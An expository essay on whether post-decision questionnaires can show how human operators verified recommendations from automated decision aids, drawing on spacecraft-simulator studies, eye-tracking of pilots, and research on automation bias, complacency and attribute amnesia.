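# Can people accurately report how they checked an automated recommendation? What questionnaires after the decision can and cannot show

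## What it means to check a recommendation, and how checking is recorded

Many people now work with systems that tell them what is wrong or what to do about it. For example, a pilot gets advice about ice on the wings, and a control-room operator gets a diagnosis of a fault. Such a system is an aid if the person remains free to accept or reject its output. Verification, or checking, means consulting information independent of the aid to test its recommendation before acting on it. Aids are usually right but occasionally wrong, so it matters whether people check. The easiest way to find out is to ask them after the decision. Their answers are retrospective reports, and psychologists have disagreed for decades about how far such reports can be trusted.

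Suppose an operator is supervising a spacecraft's life-support system in a simulator. A red alarm comes on and the automated aid displays a diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, nitrogen should be flowing at its standard rate. The operator can check this because the simulator gives independent access to tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. Each stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and disappears again after ten seconds. The operator clicks on the nitrogen flow meter and one of the tanks, then confirms the diagnosis. But the nitrogen flow was well below standard, so the diagnosis was wrong. The simulation stops at once, and a researcher asks which fault the aid had proposed, which readings the operator had consulted, and how those readings related to one another. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*,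 asked participants these questions using a standard questionnaire, the Automation Verification Questionnaire (AVQ).

The operator replies, quite sincerely, that they checked the nitrogen flow. Whether the reply is true depends on what "checked" means.

### Five senses of "checked"

In the least demanding sense, checking means opening the reading. The operator clicks on the flow meter and a number appears. The click shows only that the reading was opened, since a person can click out of habit while already looking somewhere else. Operators in the simulator have reason to look elsewhere because they must also write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appears at random.

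Fixating the reading means that the operator's eyes came to rest on the number. This too can happen without the operator registering that the flow is low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

An operator may take in a value and still not see that it conflicts with the recommendation. To recognize that a low flow reading conflicts, the operator has to connect it with what the diagnosis implies. In the simulator, several faults resemble one another, and often only the relation between two readings tells them apart. An operator could take in both readings correctly and never compare them.

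The last part of checking is giving the conflict weight in the decision. An operator may notice that the flow is too low for the diagnosis and follow the aid anyway, perhaps because they think the meter is broken. That is plausible in a system where a defective sensor is one of the possible faults. Researchers call it discounting when a person has the contradictory information and sets it aside.

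These five usually come in order, each presupposing the one before, but the order depends on the equipment as much as on the mind. Where gauges are always on display, the operator doesn't need to open anything. Some evidence isn't visual. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study of icing in flight, in which the feel of the aircraft contradicted the aid. Some checks also require the operator to act. For the most complex faults in the simulator, reading the meters is not enough to distinguish two similar diagnoses, so the operator has to intervene in the system and watch how it responds.

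### What each record can reveal

Researchers have four main kinds of evidence about a check, none of which covers all five senses of "check". A log automatically records what a person opened, clicked or did, and when. An eye tracker estimates where the person looked. A retrospective report gives the person's own account, and the final decision shows only whether they accepted the recommendation.

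| Record | Opened it | Fixated it | Took in the value | Saw the conflict | Gave it weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Yes | No | A hint, from time spent | A hint, from time spent | No |
| Eye tracker | Only with a record of the screen | Yes | A hint, from length of gaze | A hint, from length of gaze | No |
| Retrospective report | The person's claim | The person's claim | Good evidence, if correct and hard to guess | The person's claim | The person's stated reason |
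| Final decision | No | No | No | A hint, if the person rejects wrong advice | A hint, if the person rejects wrong advice |

Timing evidence calls for some caution. An operator who lingers over a reading that contradicts the diagnosis has probably noticed something odd, but a side task or a wandering mind can also cause a pause. A practised operator may also need only a glance to take in a number.

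Retrospective reports are hard to interpret because operators can guess. When the aid is right, an operator who remembers the diagnosis can infer the nitrogen flow and report it correctly without having looked. When the aid is wrong, the diagnosis implies a different value from the one displayed, so a correct answer is much stronger evidence that the operator looked. Reports of having seen the conflict are even harder to interpret. An operator who remembers both numbers may compare them for the first time when the researcher asks how they were related, and may then honestly believe that they had seen the conflict all along.

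The decision alone is the poorest record of whether someone checked. A person will accept a correct recommendation whether they checked everything or nothing, so experimenters slip a wrong one into the session. Even then, someone may reject the wrong recommendation because they distrust the aid in general, without having noticed anything about this case.

### Automation bias, complacency and the two errors

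Automation bias is using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, describe automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). A person who reads "dry" in a phone's weather forecast and leaves the umbrella at home, despite black clouds outside the window, has made that replacement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply the term to AI. They define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and warn that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Their definition is easier to apply, but the older one is more useful for studying checking because it separates seeking from processing. A log is good evidence of seeking but poor evidence of processing, which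 begins only after the person has opened the information.

Complacency means checking an aid less than the task requires. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, use the standard example of a pilot who relies on the autopilot so much that they neglect to monitor it. A driver is also complacent if they let a lane-keeping system steer and look up from the radio only now and then. Complacent people may make no mistakes, since the aid may be right every time. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, observe that researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. But the two overlap whenever a person accepts a recommendation without checking it.

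The phrase "than the task requires" has drawn criticism. SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety, objects that to call someone complacent, an observer must show that they sampled a variable less often than was optimal, and the optimal rate is very hard to define for a person monitoring a changing system. This is a good objection for air traffic control, but it has less force in the spacecraft simulator, where every fault has its own symptoms and, for most faults, two to four particular readings are enough to settle whether a diagnosis is right. The smallest sufficient set of readings is the necessary information, and researchers can measure checking by comparing a log against it. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) does this with a score that runs from zero, for no attempt at verification, to one, for a complete check. Manzey and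 colleagues further distinguished necessary readings from those that are merely relevant. An operator who stops opening the merely relevant ones saves effort without neglecting the task. Few real jobs have a list of necessary readings, and without one a researcher can report what a person opened but not whether it was enough.

Many aids both raise alarms and recommend actions, and Bahner and colleagues link a different kind of error to each function. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the aid did not alert them to it. For example, a writer who leaves proofreading to a spell checker might send a letter with "form" in place of "from". A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong recommendation even though available information contradicts it, as when a driver obeys the navigation system and turns into a street with a "road closed" sign. Questionnaires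 about checking deal mostly with commission errors, because those involve a recommendation to ask about.

The driver's mistake could have happened in more than one way. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes people who never look for other information from people who notice it but discount it in favour of the automated source. To separate these explanations, Skitka wrote scenarios that made automated and non-automated information equally prominent, so that failing to look something up could no longer explain the error. Manzey and colleagues add a third possibility, that people look at the information without noticing it. So the driver may not have glanced at the sign, may have glanced at it without reading it, or may have read it and decided that the navigation system had newer information. The driver ends up in the same closed street in each case, but the remedies differ.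 Reminding people to check might help a driver who never glanced at the sign, but it would not help one who read it.

### What did you do, what did you see, and why?

Researchers cannot distinguish these histories by the decision, and can do so only in part with a log, so they ask people questions. They may ask what a person did, what they saw, or why they decided as they did. There is no reason to expect the answers to these different questions to be equally accurate.

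"What did you do?" is about the operator's actions, namely which readings they opened and perhaps in which order. A researcher with a log can check the answer against it item by item. "What did you see?" is about content, such as the level of the nitrogen flow or its relation to another reading. A researcher can compare this answer with what the display showed at the time, which the simulator can also store. The AVQ consists of questions of these two sorts and one about what the aid had proposed. "Why did you decide so?" is about reasons, which no instrument records. An experimenter can at best vary a supposed reason between groups and see whether the decisions change.

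A person can also answer each question without remembering the event. An operator who opens the nitrogen flow meter at almost every alarm can assume they opened it this time and report that they did. They can then give a meter reading that fits the diagnosis, and the reason any sensible operator would have had for accepting the diagnosis. Psychologists call this a reconstruction, an account built from expectation or general knowledge instead of memory. Reconstructions are often correct, which makes them hard to detect. The operator's report of opening the meter will be right most of the time and wrong when they skipped it, which may well be the case the researcher cares about.

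Some questions put to users of an aid are about effort or trust rather than checking. Skitka asked people at the end of a session to rate, from one to seven, how far they agreed with statements about their own effort. Manzey and colleagues asked how much people trusted the aid. Ratings like these summarise an attitude or a whole session. They may measure trust or effort well, but they cannot replace an account of what a person consulted before a particular decision, because someone can report high trust and still check every reading.

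Researchers hold four main views about what to do with reports of checking, and the views differ partly because their holders have different questions in mind:

- Rely on behaviour: what people opened and clicked is the measure of checking, and their own accounts of it are unnecessary.
- Combine behaviour with immediate questions: a log shows what a person opened, and only their answers, given before memory fades, can show whether they took it in.
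- Treat reports as reconstructions: people asked about their own thinking mostly work out a plausible answer, so that even a correct report is weak evidence that they remember.
- Accept reports given under the right conditions: people can say accurately what they were attending to if they report it promptly and do not have to explain it.

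## The case for recording behaviour instead of asking

When something goes wrong on a flight deck or in a control room, investigators often conclude that the operator was complacent because they missed a signal. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), an article on how people monitor automated systems, Moray and Inagaki objected to this reasoning. They thought it unfair to blame operators for missed signals because "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

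Suppose an operator has twenty gauges and can read only one at a time. The best schedule might be to check a very reliable pump once every ten minutes. If the pump fails and wrecks the system within four minutes, an operator who follows that schedule can still miss the failure, so missing it doesn't prove that they monitored badly. A clean record doesn't prove good monitoring either, because an operator who never checks the pump will also have a clean record until it fails.

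Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to first state how often an ideal operator would look, and to call a person complacent only if they looked less often than that. They call the ideal pattern "eutactic", roughly "well-ordered", and an operator can depart from it by checking too much as well as too little. On this view, errors and opinions are both poor substitutes for a measure of checking. Operators may feel that they were careful without knowing how often they looked or how often they should have.

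Defining an optimal monitoring strategy can change the judgement of people whom earlier researchers called complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. When the modellers applied these penalties to data from earlier experiments, people whose automation had constant, high reliability did incur high penalties for how they monitored it. But their penalties fell over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. Surprisingly, the model's best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. Many people would think it sensible to look less often at something that seldom fails, and a modeller who set the penalties differently might arrive at a different optimum.

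### Scoring a check in the spacecraft simulator

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) set such an optimum for checking a diagnosis in AutoCAMS, the spacecraft simulator from the nitrogen flow example. Manzey and colleagues credit them as the first to measure complacency this way.

The simulated life-support system runs by itself until something breaks. The revised version that Manzey and colleagues used has nine possible faults, such as a leaking valve, a blocked valve or a defective sensor. The operator has to choose a repair order from a menu and then control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. If the order was wrong, the warning light stays red and the operator must keep controlling the part by hand until they send the right one.

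The operator has to click a reading to see it, so every reading consulted leaves a record. The score is the share of the necessary readings that the operator opens between the alarm and the first repair order.

If a fault requires four readings, an operator who opens three of them before sending the order scores 75%. Opening readings that aren't required, or opening the fourth after sending the order, does not raise the score. The most complex faults require two readings and two interventions in the system, and the interventions count too, so an operator who opens both readings but makes neither intervention scores 50%.

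The score is better as a measure of how much of the required checking a person did than of how well the check protects against a wrong diagnosis. An operator needs all the necessary readings to tell whether the diagnosis is right. One who scores 75% may have skipped the reading that contradicts the aid, and a check without that reading cannot catch the error.

In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. They had generally been accepting diagnoses without checking them properly, and this habit was stronger among participants who had never seen the aid fail. We would expect this pattern in the scores if inadequate checking leads to errors.

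### What clicks reveal that ratings miss

Recording behaviour can also separate attitudes that people may not separate themselves. Bahner and colleagues, with Elepfandt in place of Hüper, showed this in another AutoCAMS experiment the same year. They analysed data from 23 participants. During training, about half experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others were only told that such failures might happen. To measure how much participants relied on the alarm, the researchers counted how many readings each participant opened per minute in the two minutes before each fault, when the aid indicated that all was well. Those who had experienced the missed alarms opened about 19 a minute, and the others about 14.

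The extra looking appears to have helped. The first time the aid missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the people who had only heard about missed alarms failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. By the second fault the aid missed, the groups hardly differed, presumably because everyone had now experienced a missed alarm. But both groups checked the aid's diagnoses to the same extent throughout, opening about 60% of the relevant readings, and they followed a wrong diagnosis about equally often. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse pattern. People who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but looked around no more than others when there was no alarm.

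So people can become warier of one thing an aid does without becoming warier of another. A single question about how much they trusted the aid would have obscured this difference. A researcher could ask about the alarm and the diagnosis separately, but would have to know beforehand that the distinction mattered. With a log, the researcher can look for the difference afterwards.

Even a careful question about trust can mislead us about how much people check. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and again at the end. They hid the question in a list of eighteen about the simulator so participants wouldn't guess its purpose. Forty-four participants completed four blocks each, and half of the participants saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis right at the start. Their trust dropped sharply,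 then slowly recovered over about twenty correct diagnoses.

These participants opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, with no significant change from one block to the next, even as their trust returned. The participants who had not seen a failure opened 92.0%, and their checking did not change significantly either, although their trust rose over the first three blocks. If trust governed checking, both groups should have checked less as their trust rose.

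Ratings and clicks both showed the same group to be warier, but they showed different trends over time. The evidence for that difference is weaker. Checking in the first group could be expected to fall by at most about five percentage points, to the second group's level, and a slow decline of that size would be hard to detect in 22 people. Still, the result shows that researchers should not treat a recovery of trust as evidence of a decline in checking.

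### Eleven people who opened everything

The first of the two experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012 poses the biggest problem for a purely behavioural measure. The participants were 56 engineering students who had never used the simulator. They spent four and a half hours learning to identify and manage all the faults, and all passed a test at the end. On the second day, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of fourteen, one without an aid and three with aids that did progressively more.

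The session had five forty-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and three of the groups had their aid in the middle three. The aid diagnosed all eighteen of those faults correctly, then misdiagnosed an extra, seventh fault in the fourth block. The participants had never seen it fail before, even in practice, but the researchers had told them it was not perfect and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

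| Group | What the aid did | Got the seventh fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | Named the fault | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and advice | Also listed the actions to take | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, advice and action | Also carried out the actions once the operator confirmed | 5 of 14 |

The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 people without an aid identified it. Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues expected people whose aid did more to make this error more often, but they found no significant difference between the three aids. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

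No one reading the earlier logs would have expected so many errors. While the aid was right, participants opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, with little change across the three blocks. The only decline was in how often they opened readings that were relevant but not necessary. Neglect was clearest in the group whose aid did the most. On the most complex faults, its members usually opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions that would have settled the diagnosis.

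Even with an average of 93.5%, many checks could have been incomplete. If every fault had needed four readings, and every incomplete check had missed exactly one, about a quarter of all checks would have been incomplete. The 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis may therefore have been the ones who skipped readings.

Of the eighteen people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, eleven had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and only seven had not. The scores of people who accepted the diagnosis did not differ significantly from the scores of people who caught the error.

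Bahner and colleagues had found something different in 2008. About three-quarters of their participants followed the wrong diagnosis, and only a fifth of those had made a complete check. Participants who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong diagnosis. One likely reason the results differ is that nearly everyone in the later experiment checked nearly everything, which left few differences in checking to explain who made the error. The later researchers also separated necessary readings from merely relevant ones, so comparing the percentages directly is risky.

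A defender of the behavioural view can accept all this. Moray and Inagaki did not claim that good monitoring would prevent every error, and by their standard the eleven were not complacent. The log is enough to show whether people seek information. But most people who study checking also want to know why wrong advice gets through, and for these eleven, the record of what they opened cannot explain that.

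### What a pause can show

Manzey and colleagues also measured how long people spent on each reading they opened. While the aid was right, people who would later accept its wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as people who would later catch the error. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who accepted the diagnosis kept to their usual pace, as if the readings were what they had expected.

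The most natural explanation is that the people who slowed down had noticed that something did not fit and were working out what it meant. If so, the pause was a result of noticing, and telling operators to look at every reading for longer would do little good. The comparison with earlier blocks makes the evidence persuasive, because if the successful participants were simply slower and more careful people, they would have taken longer from the start.

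Manzey and colleagues concluded that many of the others had looked at the readings without noticing that they contradicted the diagnosis. They thought it unlikely that these participants had noticed the contradiction but misunderstood it, since it was unambiguous and all of them were well trained. They also thought it unlikely that participants had noticed the contradiction and disregarded it.

The timing supports this last claim less well. Someone who saw the low nitrogen flow and immediately decided that the meter must be faulty would not have slowed down either. The figure for people who accepted the wrong diagnosis is also an average that includes the seven who had not opened everything, so it cannot show what happened in each of the eleven complete checks. Manzey and colleagues acknowledged that the data were not fully conclusive, and in their second experiment they gave participants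 the AVQ straight after the decision.

### Following the eyes

A better instrument might solve the problem if the eleven were looking at something else when the readings appeared. A researcher could put the information where people are bound to look, or track their eyes.

In earlier experiments on complacency, people doing one task by hand often failed to notice when an automated task elsewhere on the screen broke down, possibly because their eyes were on the manual task. Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this explanation in *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation* (1997) by laying the automated task over the manual one. People still missed the breakdowns, so having to look away cannot have been the whole reason for the earlier failures. But even when the tasks overlap, a person may look only at the parts of the display that belong to one of them.

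Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of twenty experienced airline pilots as they flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour. The researchers arranged for several things to go wrong with the automation during the flight. In one case, the aircraft was cruising in a mode that would keep it from starting its descent at the planned point, and the display showed the name of that mode. Four of the twenty pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent was due. Nine of the other sixteen looked directly at the name of the wrong mode and did nothing about it.

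Mumaw and Billman revisit this result in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* and consider two explanations. The pilots may not have registered which mode they were looking at, or they may have registered it without understanding that the aircraft would not descend. Many of those whose aircraft flew past the planned point were surprised, so it is unlikely that they had seen the problem and chosen to ignore it. But pilots would be equally surprised whether they had missed the mode or failed to understand it, and the two problems need different training.

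Fixations can mislead in other ways. Mumaw and Billman cite research by Casner and Schooler in which pilots' minds wandered during monitoring. A pilot can also look at a display while concentrating on a complicated radio message. Expectation matters too, as in the Spanair flight 5022 accident, where a visual check failed to reveal that the flaps were wrongly set for take-off. An eye tracker can also miss something the pilot noticed, because pilots can pick up movement, such as a rapid change in altitude, from the corner of the eye without fixating on it. AutoCAMS largely avoids this last problem by hiding its readings, so a missing click is good evidence that the person did not consult the reading.

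Mumaw and Billman suggest that the best evidence of awareness may be what the pilot does next. If a pilot sees the wrong mode and promptly selects the right one, it is reasonable to conclude that they noticed it and understood it. The same goes for an operator in AutoCAMS who rejects the aid's diagnosis and orders the correct repair, since they would be unlikely to pick the right fault out of nine by luck. These inferences need no questionnaire, but they work only for people who get things right. When a pilot fixates the wrong mode and does nothing, we cannot tell from the inaction whether attention or understanding failed. Sarter and colleagues dealt with this by also asking the pilots how each mode behaves.

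## The Automation Verification Questionnaire, and what a wrong answer shows

Suppose two operators open the nitrogen flow meter and accept a diagnosis that the reading contradicts. One never registered the number, while the other saw that it was low but trusted the aid anyway. Their logs are identical, and an eye tracker might not distinguish them either. Combining the log with immediate questions would help, because only the operator who saw the low number should be able to report what the meter showed.

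The log in turn identifies operators who skipped the meter but assume they looked at it as usual. So researchers who favour the combination need only assume that a trained person who took in a reading can report it moments later, not that people generally report their own behaviour accurately. If so, a wrong answer from someone who opened the reading means they did not take it in. Whether the AVQ shows what its designers think it shows depends mostly on this assumption.

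### Stopping the simulation at the decision

Reichenbach and colleagues first reported the experiment in 2010. The same three researchers published it again in 2012, as the second of two experiments in Manzey and colleagues. The 2010 paper calls the questions an "SA inquiry" (SA stands for situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them), and the 2012 paper calls them the AVQ.

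The participants were 88 engineering students, who came in on three days. On the first day they spent about four hours learning to diagnose and manage seven faults without help. On the second they took a 45-minute simulator test, and only those who passed went on. This training matters for the questionnaire because someone who had never understood the readings might fail to report them for that reason alone. On the third day the students began using the aid, which named the fault and carried out the repair once they confirmed it. As in the first experiment, the aid was right throughout a short practice, and the researchers warned everyone to cross-check it.

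The researchers then randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. In every group, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. The groups differed in how many correct diagnoses came before it and in whether the aid had already failed once at the start.

| Failure at the start? | Correct diagnoses before the final one | Followed the final, wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 |
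| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 |

An early failure made people more careful. Only 2 of the 44 who had seen one followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. A longer run of good advice did not significantly change the number of errors, although the researchers had expected it to produce more.

The experimenters told all the participants to expect five half-hour blocks, although half would do only one and the rest four, so nobody could anticipate the end and take extra care. The program stopped as soon as the participant accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. If it had continued after a wrong repair, the warning light would have stayed red, and participants who saw it might have revised their memories to fit. However, participants who were expecting more blocks may have guessed from the sudden stop that they had just made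 a mistake.

The researchers then asked operators what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had consulted and how those readings were related. The first question matters because an operator who thought the aid had proposed a blocked valve, when it had proposed a leaking one, could have checked carefully against the wrong diagnosis. The question about relations is the hardest and matters most for telling similar faults apart.

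### Sorting the eleven errors

Eleven people followed the final diagnosis. To find out why, the researchers first used the log to check whether each person had opened every necessary reading between the alarm and the decision. If not, they put the error down to an incomplete check, whatever the person said afterwards. They classified the others by their answers. Those who could not report the contradictory information had checked without awareness, meaning they had looked at it without noticing it, while those who could report it had discounted it.

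| Log | Answers | Classification | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one necessary reading unopened | Not needed | Incomplete check | 6 |
| All necessary readings opened | Could not report the contradictory information | Check without awareness | 4 |
| All necessary readings opened | Could report the contradictory information | Discounting | 1 |

Three of the four people in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow they had checked was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings, although the log showed that he had opened both. The person in the last row knew about all the contradictory information but could not give a clear reason for following the aid.

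Manzey and colleagues conclude that most errors of this kind happen because people withdraw their attention, either skipping readings or taking in little from the ones they open. By their count, ten of the eleven errors fit this pattern, and only one looks like the deliberate misjudgement that the word "bias" suggests.

The three people who misreported the nitrogen flow correctly reported that they had checked it, but were wrong about what they had seen. If the researchers had asked only whether they had checked the flow, all three could truthfully have said yes, and the error would have gone unnoticed. This is good evidence that, even moments after a decision, someone can accurately report making a check while misreporting what it showed.

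Suppose an operator opens the flow meter, fails to notice the low number, and also skips one of the tanks. Because the researchers start with the log, they would count this only as an incomplete check, even though the reading that contradicted the aid was on the screen. Some of the six may have failed in both ways. Neither paper reports their answers, which might have settled this, or whether any of them claimed to have opened the readings they skipped. That information would have given a first estimate for this task of the false-claim rate, the share of people who did not make a check but report that they did.

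### How far five people can take the argument

Four out of five is 80%, but five people are too few to reliably estimate how often people who check everything and still follow wrong advice fail to report what the readings said. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%, so the result is compatible with most such people being able to report the readings, and with hardly any being able to.

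Manzey and colleagues compare these five people with the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis. Only 4 of the 77, about 5%, could not recall all the necessary readings they had cross-checked. If both groups had been equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 2 of every 10,000 experiments. The small sample makes the rate very uncertain, but the difference between the two groups' answers is almost certainly real.

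The meaning of the difference is less clear, because the two figures seem to describe failures on different questions. Going by the papers' wording, four of the 77 could not recall which readings they had checked, while four of the five could not correctly report what the readings showed. Naming the readings may be much easier, since a trained operator knows which ones to check for a given diagnosis and can list them without remembering the last two minutes.

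The 77 would be a weak baseline even if everyone had answered the same question. They had noticed that something was wrong, and people tend to remember a number they didn't expect. They had probably also spent longer on it, as the successful participants in the first experiment did. A better baseline would be people who opened a reading, took it in and found nothing odd about it. We don't know what share of them could report the value a minute later, and it might be far below 95%.

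The 77 could also have given their answers without remembering any numbers, by working out the nitrogen flow from the diagnosis they ended up believing. If everyone in the experiment had done this, those who thought the aid was wrong and had the correct fault in mind would have correctly deduced that the flow was low, and those who believed the aid would have wrongly deduced that it was standard. The actual answers roughly fit this pattern. The 77 had certainly noticed something, because they rejected the diagnosis, but their later answers add little to the evidence of that rejection.

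### When a right answer needs no memory

The same problem is worse when the aid is right, as it usually is outside the laboratory, because even an operator who never opened the meter can then answer correctly. The AVQ avoids this because the researchers used it only after a wrong diagnosis. If people answered the same questions after ordinary, correct recommendations, they would report the readings very well, but we could learn almost nothing from their answers.

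A researcher who wants to know whether people take in readings when the aid is right should therefore ask about a value that the diagnosis does not predict. Suppose the oxygen tank may be at any of four levels, all equally likely whatever the fault, and the operator has to pick the right one afterwards. Someone who never looked will be right a quarter of the time. If a share *m* of people remember the level and the rest guess among *k* options, the share who answer correctly will be

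*c* = *m* + (1 − *m*)/*k*,

which gives *m* = (*c* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*). With four options and 70% correct answers, *m* is 60%.

The drawback is that operators usually have no reason to remember a value the diagnosis does not predict. They may look at the tank, see that it is not empty, and move on. If they then choose the wrong level, that doesn't show that they never looked, or even that they looked carelessly. It takes some ingenuity to write a question whose answer is hard to guess but is also something the operator needed to know.

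### Unnoticed, misread or forgotten

The three people who reported a standard nitrogen flow gave exactly the value that the wrong diagnosis implied. The 2012 paper mentions this, but the 2010 paper does not. It matters because they could have arrived at that answer in several ways. They may have been attending to something else, perhaps the carbon dioxide entry that was due every minute, so that they never took in the number and later inferred it from the diagnosis. They may have misread the number because they expected a standard one. Or they may have read it correctly, forgotten it before the question came, and then worked out what it must have been.

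Manzey and colleagues favour inattention as the explanation. But the operators could also have forgotten the reading, even though they had opened it to make a decision and the questions followed at once. Psychologists have found that people can lose information surprisingly fast after using it. Chen and Wyble's *Amnesia for Object Attributes* reports four experiments in which people could not name an attribute of something they had just seen, such as which letter it was, even though they had attended to it and been fully aware of it. *Paying Attention Doesn’t Mean You’ll Remember What You Saw*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of this research, reports that only 25% picked the correct letter when the question came as a surprise, no better than guessing. Chen and Wyble call this attribute amnesia.

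How well people can report what they just saw can depend a lot on whether they expect the question. In *Neural dissociation of attention and working memory through inhibitory control* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), 49 people searched a display for a face and reported where it was. They gave the right location almost 98% of the time, so they must have been finding the face. But when the researchers unexpectedly asked which face it had been, only 24 people chose correctly. At least 34 did on each later question of this kind. The task had not changed, but people now knew they might need to remember the face.

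O'Donnell, Shen and colleagues, who review this research, argue that attribute amnesia is neither a failure to perceive nor ordinary forgetting. *Attribute amnesia reflects a lack of memory consolidation* attributes it to a failure to store the information firmly. If so, an operator might use a reading without ever forming a lasting memory of it. This directly threatens the AVQ's assumption that a person who took in a reading can report it moments later.

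Some features of the Berlin experiment make attribute amnesia a plausible explanation. The published procedure mentions no warning that questions about the readings would follow. The readings were also thoroughly familiar by the third day, and *Attribute amnesia is greatly reduced with novel stimuli* indicates that familiarity strengthens the effect. Attribute amnesia has little effect on memory for location, and the three operators fit this pattern, since they knew which meter they had looked at but not what it had shown.

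Other features count against it. Attribute amnesia almost disappears when people have to hold the information in mind for a short time. To compare two readings, an operator usually has to remember one while looking at the other, unless both are open at once. People who really made the comparison should therefore have been protected, unlike those who only glanced at each reading in turn to see that it looked all right.

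The strongest reason to doubt the amnesia explanation is that it explains the three operators' answers but not their decision. In the laboratory tasks, people find the letter or the face, which shows that they used the attribute. The operators did nothing to show that they had used the low flow. They acted as if the flow were standard, and then said that it was. If they failed to notice the number, or misread it, a single failure explains both the decision and the answer. If they took it in and forgot it, we still have to explain why trained operators accepted a diagnosis that the number ruled out. They might have failed to connect the number with the diagnosis, or decided to disregard it, but inattention and misreading are simpler explanations.

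The fourth operator's error is harder to classify. He could not recall how two readings were related, which we would expect if he had not taken them in, but also if he had taken in both and never compared them. In the second case, "looking without noticing" describes his error only in the sense that he didn't notice what the readings meant together.

Studies of other monitoring tasks offer some indirect support for inattention. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, experienced and inexperienced CCTV operators described what they saw as they watched, then filled in a questionnaire. They reported more detections in the questionnaire than in the running commentary. If people had been noticing things and forgetting them, we would expect the opposite. But people do not say aloud everything they notice, and a questionnaire may prompt them to claim they noticed things they did not.

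*Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness* tested forgetting more directly, by checking whether people's ratings of their awareness of an object depended on how long ago it had last appeared. If people had seen the objects and gradually forgotten them, their ratings should have been lower after longer gaps, but the study found no such relation. This is a good argument against gradual forgetting but a poor one against attribute amnesia, which can set in within a second and so would already have occurred by the shortest gaps.

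### Does a wrong answer mean that nothing got in?

Even if the operators were not attending to the number, they may have taken in some information about it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on about 25,000 people in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. In their first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared off to one side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The researchers then told them that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had denied noticing anything, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

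That figure could mean that most of these people had a little information about the line, or equally that about a quarter of them knew where it was and the rest guessed. In a later experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

Part of the explanation is that people are cautious about saying yes. To measure this, Nartker and colleagues asked the same question of people who had been shown nothing extra. In their largest experiment, participants counted how often some moving squares bounced while an unexpected shape crossed the screen for five seconds. Of those who saw a display with the shape, 71% said that they had noticed something. About 7% said so when there was no shape. From these two rates one can calculate a measure of caution,

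*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *H* is the rate of correct "yes" answers, *F* is the rate of false ones, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. Here *z*(*H*) is about 0.55 and *z*(*F*) about −1.45, so *c* is 0.45. Zero would mean no leaning either way, and a positive value means that people lean towards "no".

The AVQ asks for the content of the readings, so this kind of caution should matter less. But an operator who is unsure still has to decide what to say. They may have a faint impression of a low number but also a diagnosis from an aid that has been right five or twenty times in a row, which makes "standard" the safer answer. An operator who answers "standard" may have had some evidence of the low flow and let a strong expectation override it.

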